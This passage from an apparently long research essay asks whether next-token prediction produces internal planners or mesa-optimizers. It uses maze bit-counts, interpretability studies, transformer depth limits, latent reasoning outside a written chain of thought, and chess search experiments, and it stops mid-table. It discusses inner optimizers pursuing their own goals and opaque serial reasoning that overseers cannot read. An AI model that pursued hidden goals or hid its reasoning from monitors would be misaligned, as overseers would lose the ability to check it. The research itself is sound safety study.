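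The same method could produce plans better than any author's. A user could describe a hundred plans, have the model predict a truthful report of how each turned out, and choose the one with the best predicted result. If the forecasts were good enough, that plan might be one that no person would have found. But the user would supply the goal and compare the results, so the predictor wouldn't need a planner of its own, beyond whatever it uses to predict the people affected by each plan.

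## When one shared planner is the cheapest way to predict many agents

Even if habits and rules of thumb could predict planners well enough, a planner might be simpler. One planner that takes the goal as an input can replace a separate set of habits for every goal. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that training tends to favour simple networks, and that a network that searches for good actions is a highly compressed version of one that stores every action. This argument's strength depends on how many goals the network has to cover and how many resources a planner needs.

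### Prediction as compression

A method called arithmetic coding is a practical way to turn a better predictor into a smaller file. It arranges all possible texts in alphabetical order along a line of length 1 and gives each text a stretch as long as its predicted probability. The code for a text is a binary fraction that falls inside its stretch. About ten binary digits are enough to pick out a stretch of length 1/1,024, so probable texts get short codes. According to *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026), the code for a text x is never longer than

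−log₂ P(x) + 2 bits

The first term is the predictor's total loss on the text. The other 2 bits cover the whole text, however long it is.

Anyone decompressing the file also needs the predictor. If the predictor's size didn't count, one could store the whole book inside it and send no file. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) therefore counts the bits needed to write down the model as well as the bits needed for the data once the model is known. Their sum is the description length.

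Gradient descent lowers only the number of bits needed to encode the data, not the number needed to describe the network. So the argument from economy also depends on training being biased towards simple networks.

### The maze in bits

Suppose the hedge maze is a grid of 10 by 10 cells and walkers always take the shortest route. One way to predict them is to store the move they make from each cell. There are four possible moves, so each takes 2 bits, and the 100 cells take 200 bits for one destination. Storing the moves for all 100 destinations takes 20,000 bits.

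Another way is to store a map and a program that finds routes on it. There are 180 borders between neighbouring cells, and one bit for each records whether a hedge blocks the way. Assume that the search program takes 1,000 bits. Naming a walker's destination takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits. For k walkers with different destinations, the totals are

stored moves: 200k bits

map and search: 1,180 + 6.6k bits

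With six destinations, the stored moves take 1,200 bits, still slightly fewer than the planner's 1,220. With seven, the planner is shorter, at 1,227 bits compared with 1,400 for the stored moves. With all 100, the planner takes about 1,840 bits and the stored moves take 20,000. If many walkers share a destination, an onlooker also has to work out each walker's destination from its path, but this takes the same work with either method.

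The 1,000 bits are only an assumption, and nobody knows how many bits a network would need for a search procedure. The threshold depends heavily on this number:

| Size of search program | Planner is shorter from |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 2 destinations |
| 1,000 bits | 7 destinations |
| 5,000 bits | 27 destinations |
| 10,000 bits | 53 destinations |
| 20,000 bits | never, with only one map |

Adding maps favors the planner. Storing moves for every destination in a second maze takes another 20,000 bits, while the planner needs only 180 bits for the new map and 664 to name the destinations. With two maps, even the 20,000-bit planning program takes fewer bits in total than stored moves.

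However, the planner gains little from new maps if each has only one destination. A map and a destination together take 187 bits, nearly as many as the 200 bits of moves they replace, so it would take 75 maps to save the 1,000 bits that the program takes up. The planner is more useful if the predictor can see the map, as the onlooker on the tower can, because the map then doesn't need to be stored, and moves stored for other mazes don't help with a new one. Text often provides a description that serves the same purpose as the map. For example, a tenant's letter may describe a dispute that has never happened before, and a planner could work from that description.

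Hubinger and colleagues suggest that a single maze might be enough for a network to learn to search, if the maze is long and complicated. A network that receives the maze as an input can either store the route or search for it. Storing the route takes 2 bits per move, so a 1,000-bit search program is shorter than the stored route once the route has more than 500 moves. A network trained on that one maze might then be able to solve every maze.

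Stored moves are a weak comparison, though, because defenders of the shortcut view would use rules of thumb. Suppose a 50-bit rule, "head towards the destination", gives the right move in 80% of cells. Correcting its mistakes takes about 104 bits per destination, so the planner becomes shorter at 11 destinations instead of seven. The predictor could also leave the mistakes uncorrected and lose about 1 bit per step, which would offset the planner's extra 1,130 bits after about 1,100 steps. Good rules of thumb delay the point at which a planner is worthwhile, but they don't remove it unless they are almost always right.

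### Whether training favours shorter predictors

*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana et al., 2025) tested whether networks trade loss against complexity in roughly this way. In one task, transformers learned to predict the colours of balls drawn from urns. Each urn had its own mixture of colours, and each training sequence came from a single urn. A network could memorize every urn's mixture and infer which urn the balls came from, or it could ignore the particular urns and estimate the mixture from the balls drawn so far. Memorizing gives a lower loss on the training urns, but the number of bits it takes grows with the number of urns.

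Networks memorized the urns when trained on few of them and used the general method when trained on many. Wurgaft and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. They predicted which method a network would use by subtracting a penalty for memorization's extra complexity from its advantage in loss, which counts for more as training continues. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data that each method needs. After they fitted three parameters, the predicted preferences correlated with the networks' behaviour at 0.98 or 0.99.

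This is good evidence that variety in the data can push a network towards a general procedure. With a moderate number of urns, however, longer training brought memorization back, and wider networks memorized more. Language models are very wide and train for a long time, so the push towards a general procedure may be weaker than the maze calculation suggests. But their data are extremely varied, and in these experiments the time before memorization returned grew faster than the number of tasks. Estimating a mixture of colours is much simpler than searching for a route, so gradient descent may find a general procedure more easily for urns than for mazes.

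### The cost of running time

Description length ignores how long a program takes to run. A search program might be short but need thousands of steps, while looking up a stored move takes very few. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that includes both, which *Algorithmic Information Theory* gives as

Kt = program length + log₂(running time)

The logarithm comes from a search that runs every possible program side by side and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. A program of length l that needs t steps will finish after about 2^l × t total steps, and the base-2 logarithm of this is l + log₂ t.

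On Levin's measure, a thousand steps of search add only about 10 bits, and a million add about 20. Adding 10 bits to the maze planner doesn't change its threshold of seven destinations. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) also describes a measure with a hard time limit, which counts only programs that finish within it. If the limit is 500 steps, this measure excludes a search that needs 1,000, however short its program is, but adds no bits for time to a search that needs 499. A forward pass has this kind of limit because its number of layers is fixed.

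Hubinger and colleagues expected penalties on description length to favour mesa-optimizers and penalties on running time to disfavour them. They also conjectured, in what they called speculation, that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A program can repeat a step a thousand times with almost no added length, but a circuit, which is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, needs a thousand copies of that step.

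Like a circuit, an ordinary transformer may need a separate copy of a repeated step in each layer, because its layers don't share parameters. If it needed a 1,000-bit search step in each of 20 layers, the search procedure would take 20,000 bits and would no longer be worthwhile for a single maze. With enough maps, the planner would still take fewer bits than the alternative, but the bit count for an ordinary program probably understates how many bits search takes in a transformer.

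### Storing distances

A network can also do most of the planning during training and only a little when it runs. Suppose it stores a few coordinates for each cell of the maze, with similar coordinates for cells that are a short walk apart. Two cells on opposite sides of a long hedge would have very different coordinates. To predict the next step, the network compares the neighbouring cells the walker can enter and picks the one whose coordinates are closest to the destination's.

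If 30 bits per cell were enough to get every step right, the coordinates would take 3,000 bits and cover all 100 destinations. Including the map and a short rule for comparing cells, the total would be larger than the planner but far smaller than the stored moves. Each prediction takes at most four comparisons, however far away the destination is, so this method fits easily within a strict time limit.

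A network like this is hard to classify. It uses one procedure for every destination and chooses among options by their scores, so it arguably meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimizer. But it never examines a route, and if gardeners moved a hedge, its coordinates would go out of date, just as the signposts would.

### The goal as an input

A shared planner saves bits only if its goal can change from one text to the next. Suppose a network's planner always aimed for the café and, at each junction with four exits, gave 80% probability to the exit leading there. Whenever a walker heading for the library took a different exit, the network would need 3.9 bits to encode that choice, compared with 0.3 if the planner had the right destination. Naming the destination takes 6.6 bits, which the network would recover after two such junctions.

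So the efficiency of sharing one planner across many agents favours planning but disfavours any one fixed goal. This supports the inner optimizer view's claim that training produces planning, but counts against its claim that the planner will come to steer the predictor towards a goal of its own. It fits the contained planning view better.

Researchers have also deliberately designed networks to take the goal as an input. The network in *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) predicts many different agents. One part summarizes an agent's behaviour in past episodes, another summarizes the current episode, and a shared part uses both summaries to predict what the agent will do.

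A defender of the inner optimizer view can reply that texts often leave the author's goal open, but the planner still needs one. The best forecast would average over the likely goals, which may mean planning for each of them. A network with limited computation might plan only once, using a default goal. If that default suited most training texts, training would put little pressure on the network to drop it, and the network might then plan with it whenever a prompt doesn't specify a goal.

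### A network with a leftover goal

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that seems to have a default of this kind. Other researchers had trained it with reinforcement learning to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in a 5 by 5 area in the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top right.

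Mini and colleagues examined about 5,000 mazes where the two routes diverged. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A prediction based on three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was right 82.4% of the time. The network was more likely to go for nearby cheese, so it seems the network went to the corner when the cheese had less influence on it.

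Mini and colleagues also found that the network's representation of the cheese's position can be edited. Halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels track where the cheese is. When they changed just one of the 32,768 activations at that point, the network often went to the corresponding place in the maze instead. Averaged over possible targets in 13 by 13 mazes, the network gave a typical step on the way to the target a probability of 0.647. Editing all 11 channels raised this to 0.695. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track it. Targets far from the usual route to the corner were harder to reach.

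These results show that several goals can share the same machinery and that a default can survive alongside them, but not that the network searches for routes. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found stronger evidence of search in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, though this network was also trained by reinforcement learning. It forms plans internally, using something that resembles a search from both ends at once, and editing the plans changes what it does.

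The cheese network never lost reward for preferring the corner, because the cheese was always there during training. But next-token training would correct a default goal that didn't match the goals of typical authors, because authors who leave their goals unstated have many different ones, and the rest of the text usually contains clues about them. Any default that survived would probably be a common human goal, at least for prompts that resemble the training text.

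Prompts unlike anything in training are a greater concern, because training has never corrected the default for them. A planner may also pick up the wrong goal from its input. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigated simple grid worlds successfully, but goal-like cues unrelated to its task biased its behaviour.

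### What an agent with many goals must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a theorem that applies whatever an agent's training or architecture. It concerns agents that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to n sub-goals, in a world that they can observe fully. The agent's chance of success must always be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then reveal how the world responds to its actions. If an action leads from one state to another with probability P, an observer can estimate P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

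√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.3, n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.07.

The proof works by giving the agent a series of bets. Suppose a gate in the maze opens 30% of the time when someone pushes it. Before pushing it 100 times, the agent must turn left to bet that it will open at most k times, or right to bet that it will open more than k times. A competent agent turns right when k is small and left when k is large. It switches near k = 30, which reveals that the probability is about 30%.

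The theorem requires goals with more than one step. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at reaching goals in the next state even though its choices contain no information about these probabilities. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, they recovered a fairly accurate model of the world even from agents that failed completely at some goals.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random and can't see everything, and reduces the number of goals they need to handle. This brings the theorem closer to language models, which produce probabilities and see only the text. A predictor of competent walkers becomes an agent that can pursue many goals if someone gives it a destination and samples moves from it. If it pursues multi-step goals well enough, it must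 contain a model of the maze.

However, a large enough table of stored moves would also satisfy the theorem. Richens and colleagues say they prove that a world model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore rules out predictors that handle many goals well while knowing little about the world, but it doesn't distinguish a planner from such a table.

### Networks trained to predict routes

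In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next token in records of taxi rides through Manhattan. Each record gave the origin and destination, followed by the turns. A transformer trained on shortest routes produced a shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. A table listing the right turn for every combination of position and destination would need about 21 million entries, while the map has only 9,846 streets.

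But the network handled detours badly. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, the share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. With 10% replaced, it fell to 8%. A planner with an accurate map could have found a new route. For a network trained on random walks, 74% of routes were still valid when three quarters of the turns were random.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) later looked inside the random-walk network and found an accurate map of the streets. They also found what they call a goal compass, which represents the direction from the taxi's current position to its destination. When they turned the compass, the taxi followed the new direction over the next 12 moves, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed it, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

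This is the clearest evidence here that prediction alone can produce a shared mechanism that takes the goal as an input, since the same compass works for destinations all over Manhattan. But following a compass is closer to using stored distances than to searching, and Beckmann and colleagues don't report that the network compares possible routes.

The network trained on shortest routes also had a compass, but a much poorer map. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify the taxi's position from this network's activations at only 13% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the random-walk network. The random-walk network was larger and had far more training data, but another network of that size, trained on slightly varied shortest routes, reached only 17%. Perhaps networks learn less of the map from efficient routes because those routes seldom show what happens after a wrong turn.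 If so, predicting competent people may require less knowledge of the alternatives they reject than the inner optimizer view suggests.

### Goals in a large language model

*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in Qwen-2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a language model for programming. The prompts listed two to four tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and included code that already completed some of them. A set of attention heads, the parts of a transformer that bring in information from earlier in the text, represents which task comes next.

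Sen Sharma and colleagues then made 250 of these heads read the task description from a different prompt, while the rest of the network still read the original. In about 94% of cases, the model carried out the next task from the other prompt, even when that prompt asked for code in a different programming language. The model seems to repeatedly read the goal from the prompt and compare it with the code written so far, rather than carry the goal forward from token to token.

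A shared procedure with a changeable goal should behave this way, but the model had training beyond next-token prediction, so the result doesn't show that prediction produced the procedure. The prompts also stated every task explicitly, so we don't know what these heads would represent if the text gave no goal.

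## How much planning fits into one pass through a transformer

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so any planner inside it has to finish within a limited number of serial steps in one pass. OLMo 7B has 32 layers, and Llama 3.1 70B has 80.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can compute only functions in the class TC⁰. A function is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can compute it for inputs of any length, using gates that check whether enough of their inputs are on. The number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The proof assumes that the transformer stores each number using bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than any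 practical network uses.

Many reasoning problems seem to lie outside TC⁰. Merrill and Sabharwal's examples include solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a set of if-then rules is consistent. These examples depend on the assumption that TC⁰ is smaller than P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time. This is widely believed but unproved, and current methods seem far from proving it. *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds* (Nag, August 2026) shows that circuits with two layers of threshold gates need nearly n³ wires to compute a certain very hard function of n bits, but TC⁰ circuits can have any fixed number of layers, and their number of wires can grow as any fixed power of n.

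Merrill and Sabharwal also list a general form of AI planning, in which the shortest plan can be exponentially long. This problem is provably outside the version of TC⁰ in their theorem, so the result doesn't depend on a conjecture. But all these results are about solving a problem perfectly for inputs of any length. A particular network might still solve every problem of the size that people write about, so we need to know how the size of the problems a network can solve depends on its number of layers.

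### Joining segments of a route

Suppose a text lists which cells of a hedge maze connect, and a network has to work out whether a walker can get from the entrance to the café. If the network followed the route one cell per layer, 10 layers would cover only 10 steps.

A better method is to join segments. If one path leads from A to B and another from B to C, then a path leads from A to C. The network can check this for every combination of cells at once. Paths start as single steps and double in length with each round of joining, so k rounds give paths of 2^k steps. If each round takes one layer, 10 layers cover 1,024 steps.

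Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can use this method. Their construction takes two layers per round and 18 layers for everything else, so a map with n places needs

18 + 2 log₂ n layers,

with the logarithm rounded up. A maze of 100 cells needs 18 + 2 × 7 = 32 layers. With 80 layers, the network could handle about 2.1 billion places.

However, the construction needs n³ blank tokens as working space, one for each combination of a start, a midpoint and an end. That is a million for the 100-cell maze, and about 10^28 for the largest map that 80 layers could handle. A real network would probably have to consider far fewer combinations. The construction also uses some attention heads that attend to later tokens, which ordinary language models don't have.

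Doubling may be close to the best method for this problem. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) compares transformers to many computers with small memories that exchange messages in rounds. For all known methods in that setting, the number of rounds needed for sparse maps seems to grow at least logarithmically with the map's size, and researchers conjecture that no faster method exists.

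Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether training finds a method of this kind, using a task similar to following five cups as someone shuffles them. Two successive shuffles are equivalent to one shuffle, so a network can combine neighbouring shuffles before working out where any cup is. They trained networks with 6 to 24 layers on 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 shuffles, and measured how many shuffles each network could track with at least 95% accuracy. Doubling that number took about 4.8 more layers. Their fitted line gives about 23 shuffles for six layers and about 310 for 24. Extra width helped much less, since doubling the width of a six-layer network from 512 to 1,024 added only about seven shuffles.

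### When each step depends on the last

Joining segments works only if the network can compute the later segments without the results of the earlier ones. Suppose some of the maze's paths have tiles that open or close gates elsewhere when the walker steps on them. Where a segment leads now depends on which gates are open when the walker reaches it. With 10 gates and 100 cells, there are 102,400 combinations of position and gate settings, and a large network might be able to cover all of them in advance. With 50 gates there are about 10^17, and the network may have to follow the walker one step at a time.

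Plans in which each action depends on the result of the last are often like this. A programmer hunting for a bug uses the result of each test to choose the next one. The tenant's third letter depends on how the landlord answered the second.

Complexity theory gives this intuition some support. Merrill and Sabharwal note that, under another unproved but standard conjecture, letting the number of layers grow with the logarithm of the input's length isn't enough for the hardest problems in P, such as calculating the output of an arbitrary logic circuit. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind mention that planning when actions have uncertain results is also thought to need more depth than this. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

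### Work done at earlier tokens

A transformer can start planning before it reaches the token where the author's decision appears. At each token, it can use results it computed at earlier tokens, so it might work out parts of a route while still processing the description of the maze.

This adds much less depth than one might expect. If a calculation at an earlier token finished in layer 30, later tokens can use its result only from layer 31 onwards. Earlier tokens therefore provide room for more parallel work, but hardly any more steps in a row. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated that the longest chain of elementary calculations in a pass is at most

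11,322 + 20 log₂ T

for a text of T tokens. A text of 131,072 tokens adds only 340 to the bound for a single token. Most of the elementary calculations in such a chain are additions inside a layer, so the total is much larger than the number of planning steps the network could take.

Room for more parallel calculation still helps. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had Claude Opus 4.5 answer 907 mostly easy competition maths problems without writing any working. It got 45% right. When the prompt included the numbers 1 to 300 after the problem, it got 51% right, and 300 words of meaningless Latin helped just as much. Repeating the problem five times also raised the score to 51%. The extra tokens contained no new information, so the model must have used them to do more calculation.

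### Preparing for later tokens

Next-token training rewards this kind of preparation, because making the calculation at one token more useful to later tokens lowers the loss on those later tokens. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) tested how much networks prepare by training some of them without this reward. Ordinary training clearly produced preparation on an artificial task designed to need it. On ordinary text, their results suggested that networks mostly compute information that helps predict the immediate next token, and then reuse it for later predictions. Larger models did more preparation that helped only later tokens.

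Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes an experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model began the second line, its internal features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. The model then wrote a line ending with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, it wrote a different line ending with "habit".

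This looks like small-scale planning, since the model had candidate endings in advance and the choice between them changed the words that came before. But Claude 3.5 Haiku had training beyond prediction, and the result may not hold for other models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word, from backward planning, in which the representation also shapes the words leading up to that word. In poetry, the models it tested tracked the rhyme and when the line was about to end, but even the large ones did no backward planning. In tests on prose, both kinds appeared and improved with scale, though forward planning developed faster.

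In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers, some only on next-token prediction. They compressed a network's entire computation on a prompt into a short code, and did the same for its final state at each token it later generated. They then measured how much the prompt's code revealed about each later state.

The answer depended on the task. When the networks wrote sentences in an artificial grammar, the code contained about a fifth as much information about the state 10 tokens later as about the first. Other networks were given a list of links between numbered points and had to write a path from a start to a goal. With two points to fill in between them, the code contained more information about the second point than the first, as if the network had worked backwards from the goal. With four points to fill in, the amount of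 information about the later ones also stayed high.

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and a decoy. A network trained only to predict the next token solved 92% of the problems with short paths. When it solved one, its internal code held 7.6 times as much information about the correct path it didn't take as about the decoy. With long paths, the network solved 60% of the problems, and the ratio was only 1.45.

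This is useful evidence that planning can arise from training on prediction alone, because no reinforcement learning was involved. But the measurements are averages over many problems, and Ustaomeroglu and colleagues don't treat them as a direct measure of planning. A network that marked every point from which the goal can be reached would hold information about both correct paths without comparing them.

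### Steps written in the text

A transformer can get past its depth limit by writing down intermediate results, often called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes an input to the first layer of the next pass, so every layer in that pass can build on a result from the last layer of the previous one. Writing 1,000 tokens of intermediate results allows 1,000 passes in a row, although each token can carry only a little information from one pass to the next.

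Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that a fixed-depth transformer still can't compute anything outside TC⁰ if the number of written steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. Adding layers at the same rate is enough to solve the maze problem, so adding layers is more efficient than adding written steps for problems that allow doubling.

Developers have relied mainly on written steps anyway. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) estimates the longest chain of elementary calculations that open models can complete between readable tokens. This chain has grown slowly in recent years, and no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 calculations. OpenAI doesn't publish its models' designs, but its chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

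Other designs could remove the limit. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it outputs a token, so its depth is the depth of one loop times the number of loops. Some experimental models feed their internal state directly into the next pass without writing a token in between. With 1,000 such passes, Sheffield and colleagues' measure would be 1,000 times as large as for a single pass. The claims here about short plans apply only to models without these features.

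### What models can solve without writing

Models can do much less in one pass than doubling would allow. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions that chain several facts together, such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. This question takes two hops, because the model needs Tesla's age before it can look up the element. With filler tokens, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions. GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% and 3.9%. No model did much better than chance with four hops.

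Some of the difficulty comes from recalling the facts rather than chaining them. When Greenblatt included tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 was perfect on two and three hops and over 75% accurate on four. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) found that models that had learned two invented facts through extra training failed to combine them without writing out their reasoning, but could sometimes combine an invented fact with one they already knew. Perhaps a network must be able to recall the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, and the extra training didn't make this possible.

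*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, 2026) tested planning more directly, with path-finding problems that require a known number of steps. The models received feedback only on their final answers and had to discover a method themselves. Very small transformers trained from scratch learned to handle up to three steps, and fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with a few examples in its prompt.

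Eight steps take only three rounds of doubling, so these models probably had enough layers to go further. Xu also found that a method learned on problems of up to five steps could work on problems of up to eight. The main obstacle seems to have been discovering the method, which is the reachability problem that Hubinger and colleagues raised in 2019. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* cites earlier work showing that transformers also have more trouble learning to find connections as the number of places on a map grows.

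These abilities are improving on some tasks. According to *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), GPT-5.5 answered 98.5% of one set of multiplication problems immediately, and all of them with filler tokens. But multiplication is easy to split into parallel parts, so this result is weak evidence about long plans.

Greenblatt's maths problems give a rough idea of how much human thinking a single answer can replace. Shown each problem five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of those it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. With up to 12,000 tokens of written reasoning, it solved 90.6% of the whole set. The time estimates are crude, and a model may use a quicker method than the student's, but a few minutes of human work is still far less than days.

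### Plans that took days

Suppose an author worked on a plan for three eight-hour days and took one mental step per second, for a total of 86,400 steps. If the steps could all be joined like segments of a route, 17 rounds of doubling would cover them, and Merrill and Sabharwal's construction would need 52 layers. But if each step depended on the result of the last and a network completed one step per layer, 80 layers would cover only the first 80 seconds of the author's work.

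Real plans lie between these extremes, but the experiments suggest that current models fall far short of the favourable one. A predictor can't reproduce three days of trial and error in one pass, but it can probably work through a few dependent steps of a novel plan, and more when the steps are familiar or easy to do in parallel.

A predictor can do better when writers show their reasoning. If a programmer's notes record each test and its result, the predictor can read the earlier steps from the page and only has to work out the next test. Finished work usually leaves these notes out, so the predictor has to guess unless it has learned the solution from someone else's text.

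Failing to anticipate an author's plan may add little to a predictor's average loss. Suppose the author chose one of 1,000 plans that seem equally likely to the predictor, and the opening lines reveal the choice. The predictor loses about 10 bits there, and can then use the revealed plan to predict the rest. Over a text of 5,000 tokens, this adds only 0.002 bits per token. Fifty such decisions would add 0.1 bits per token, which is enough to matter, but only a planner that could reproduce the author's reasoning would avoid all of that loss. A planner that looks a few steps ahead could avoid part of it on many texts, so training rewards short-range planning much more clearly than it rewards the ability to replay days of work.

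## Predicting human game moves with and without search

Board games allow a fairly direct test of whether planning helps to predict planners. Researchers can train a network on people's moves, count how often its top prediction matches the person's move, then add a search program and count again. The rules specify the player's goal and the immediate effect of every move, so the search program starts with information that a text predictor would have to infer.

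### A chess network without search

Chess websites often make their engines beatable by limiting how many moves ahead the engines search. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) tested whether such engines play like people. They compared the engines with Maia, a set of networks that predict human moves without any search. Maia uses the design of the game-playing program AlphaZero, but learns from people's games rather than by playing against itself, as AlphaZero does. Maia has nine networks, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900. Each learned from 12 million games, according to the University of Toronto CSSLab, which developed Maia.

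The test left out opening moves, which people often memorize, and moves made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. Depth-limited versions of the engine Stockfish matched the human move about 35 to 40% of the time. The Maia networks' accuracy ranged from 46%, when the network for 1900-rated players predicted 1100-rated players, to over 52%. No engine exceeded 46% on any group of players.

Limiting an engine's depth doesn't make it play like a weak player. Even a version of Stockfish that searched only one move ahead matched 1900-rated players better than 1100-rated ones. Weak players make characteristic mistakes, which Maia can partly learn. When someone made a very bad mistake, such as leaving a queen to be captured, Maia predicted that exact move more than a quarter of the time.

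However, Maia had learned from human games and Stockfish had not, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search. In *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024), increasing Stockfish's depth from 3 to 15 raised its accuracy at predicting moves from 36.2% to 36.9% for the weakest group of players and from 40.7% to 44.6% for the strongest. The larger gain for strong players may mean that they look further ahead, or only that deeper engines find better moves and strong players play more of them.

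### Adding search to a human-trained network

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, added search to networks that already predicted people well, including three of the Maia networks. They used Monte Carlo tree search, which relies on two outputs of the network: the probability that a person would play each move, and an estimate of the game's result, from 1 for a win to −1 for a loss. The program simulates lines of play from the current position. At each step of a line, it picks the move with the highest value of

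Q + c × p × √N / (n + 1)

Q is the average result so far of lines that used the move, and p is the network's probability for the move. N is the number of lines that have continued from this position, and n is the number of those that used the move. When a line reaches a position the program hasn't examined, the network estimates the result there, and the program updates the average for every move along the line. After 50 lines, the program predicts the move it tried most often.

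The setting c controls how closely the search follows the human-trained network. Suppose the network gives move A a probability of 0.6 and move B 0.3. Of the first 25 lines, 16 began with A and averaged a result of 0, and nine began with B and averaged 0.1. If c is 2, A scores 0.35 and B scores 0.40, so the search tries B next. If c is 10, A scores 1.76 and B scores 1.60, so the search tries A again. The search approximately maximizes the expected result minus a penalty for departing from the network's predictions, and the penalty grows with c.

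Jacob and colleagues found these percentages of moves predicted correctly:

| Players | Network alone | c = 10 | c = 5 | c = 2 | c = 1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Chess, rated 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

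At the best setting, search increased prediction accuracy by 0.2 percentage points for players rated 1100, 0.5 for 1500 and 1.1 for 1900. The standard errors are about 0.1, so the gain for the weakest players is close to zero. When c was too low, search made the predictions worse than the network's own. This probably explains why earlier researchers, who used an ordinary engine's settings, found that search reduced accuracy.

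Search also improved the probabilities the program gave to people's moves. The log loss fell by 1.5% for players rated 1900 and by 2.1% for Go professionals.

The gain also tended to grow with thinking time. For players rated 1900, it was 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds per move, though the second figure comes from a small sample. We would expect this if search captures some of the planning people do when they have time.

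These small changes in accuracy had a large effect on play. With c at 2, the 1900 network with search scored 88% against the same network without it. Without search, this network plays well below the level of the people it learned from, except in very fast games. Planning seems to change only a few moves, often ones that decide the game. Prediction loss counts every move equally, so predicting those few correctly lowers it only modestly.

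Search didn't clearly improve predictions in Diplomacy, a game in which seven players move at the same time. At one setting, Jacob and colleagues' program with search predicted people's moves about as well as the network alone and scored 1.4 times as much. But it looked only one turn ahead, so this is a weak test of longer plans.

### More search where people think longer

*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* describes Allie, a transformer that predicts a player's next move, how long they will think about it and who will win. Allie's search simulates about 50 lines per move on average, but more when it predicts that a person would think longer. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with actual thinking times. A network can therefore estimate when someone will pause to plan, perhaps without working out the plan.

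Search raised Allie's overall accuracy at predicting human moves only from 55.7% to 55.9%, whether the program varied the amount of search or kept it constant. The improvement came from predictions for players rated 2300 and above.

The effect on playing strength was again much larger. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports 7,483 games that versions of Allie and Maia played against 2,412 people online. The goal was to play at each opponent's level, and these were the differences in rating points:

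| System | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
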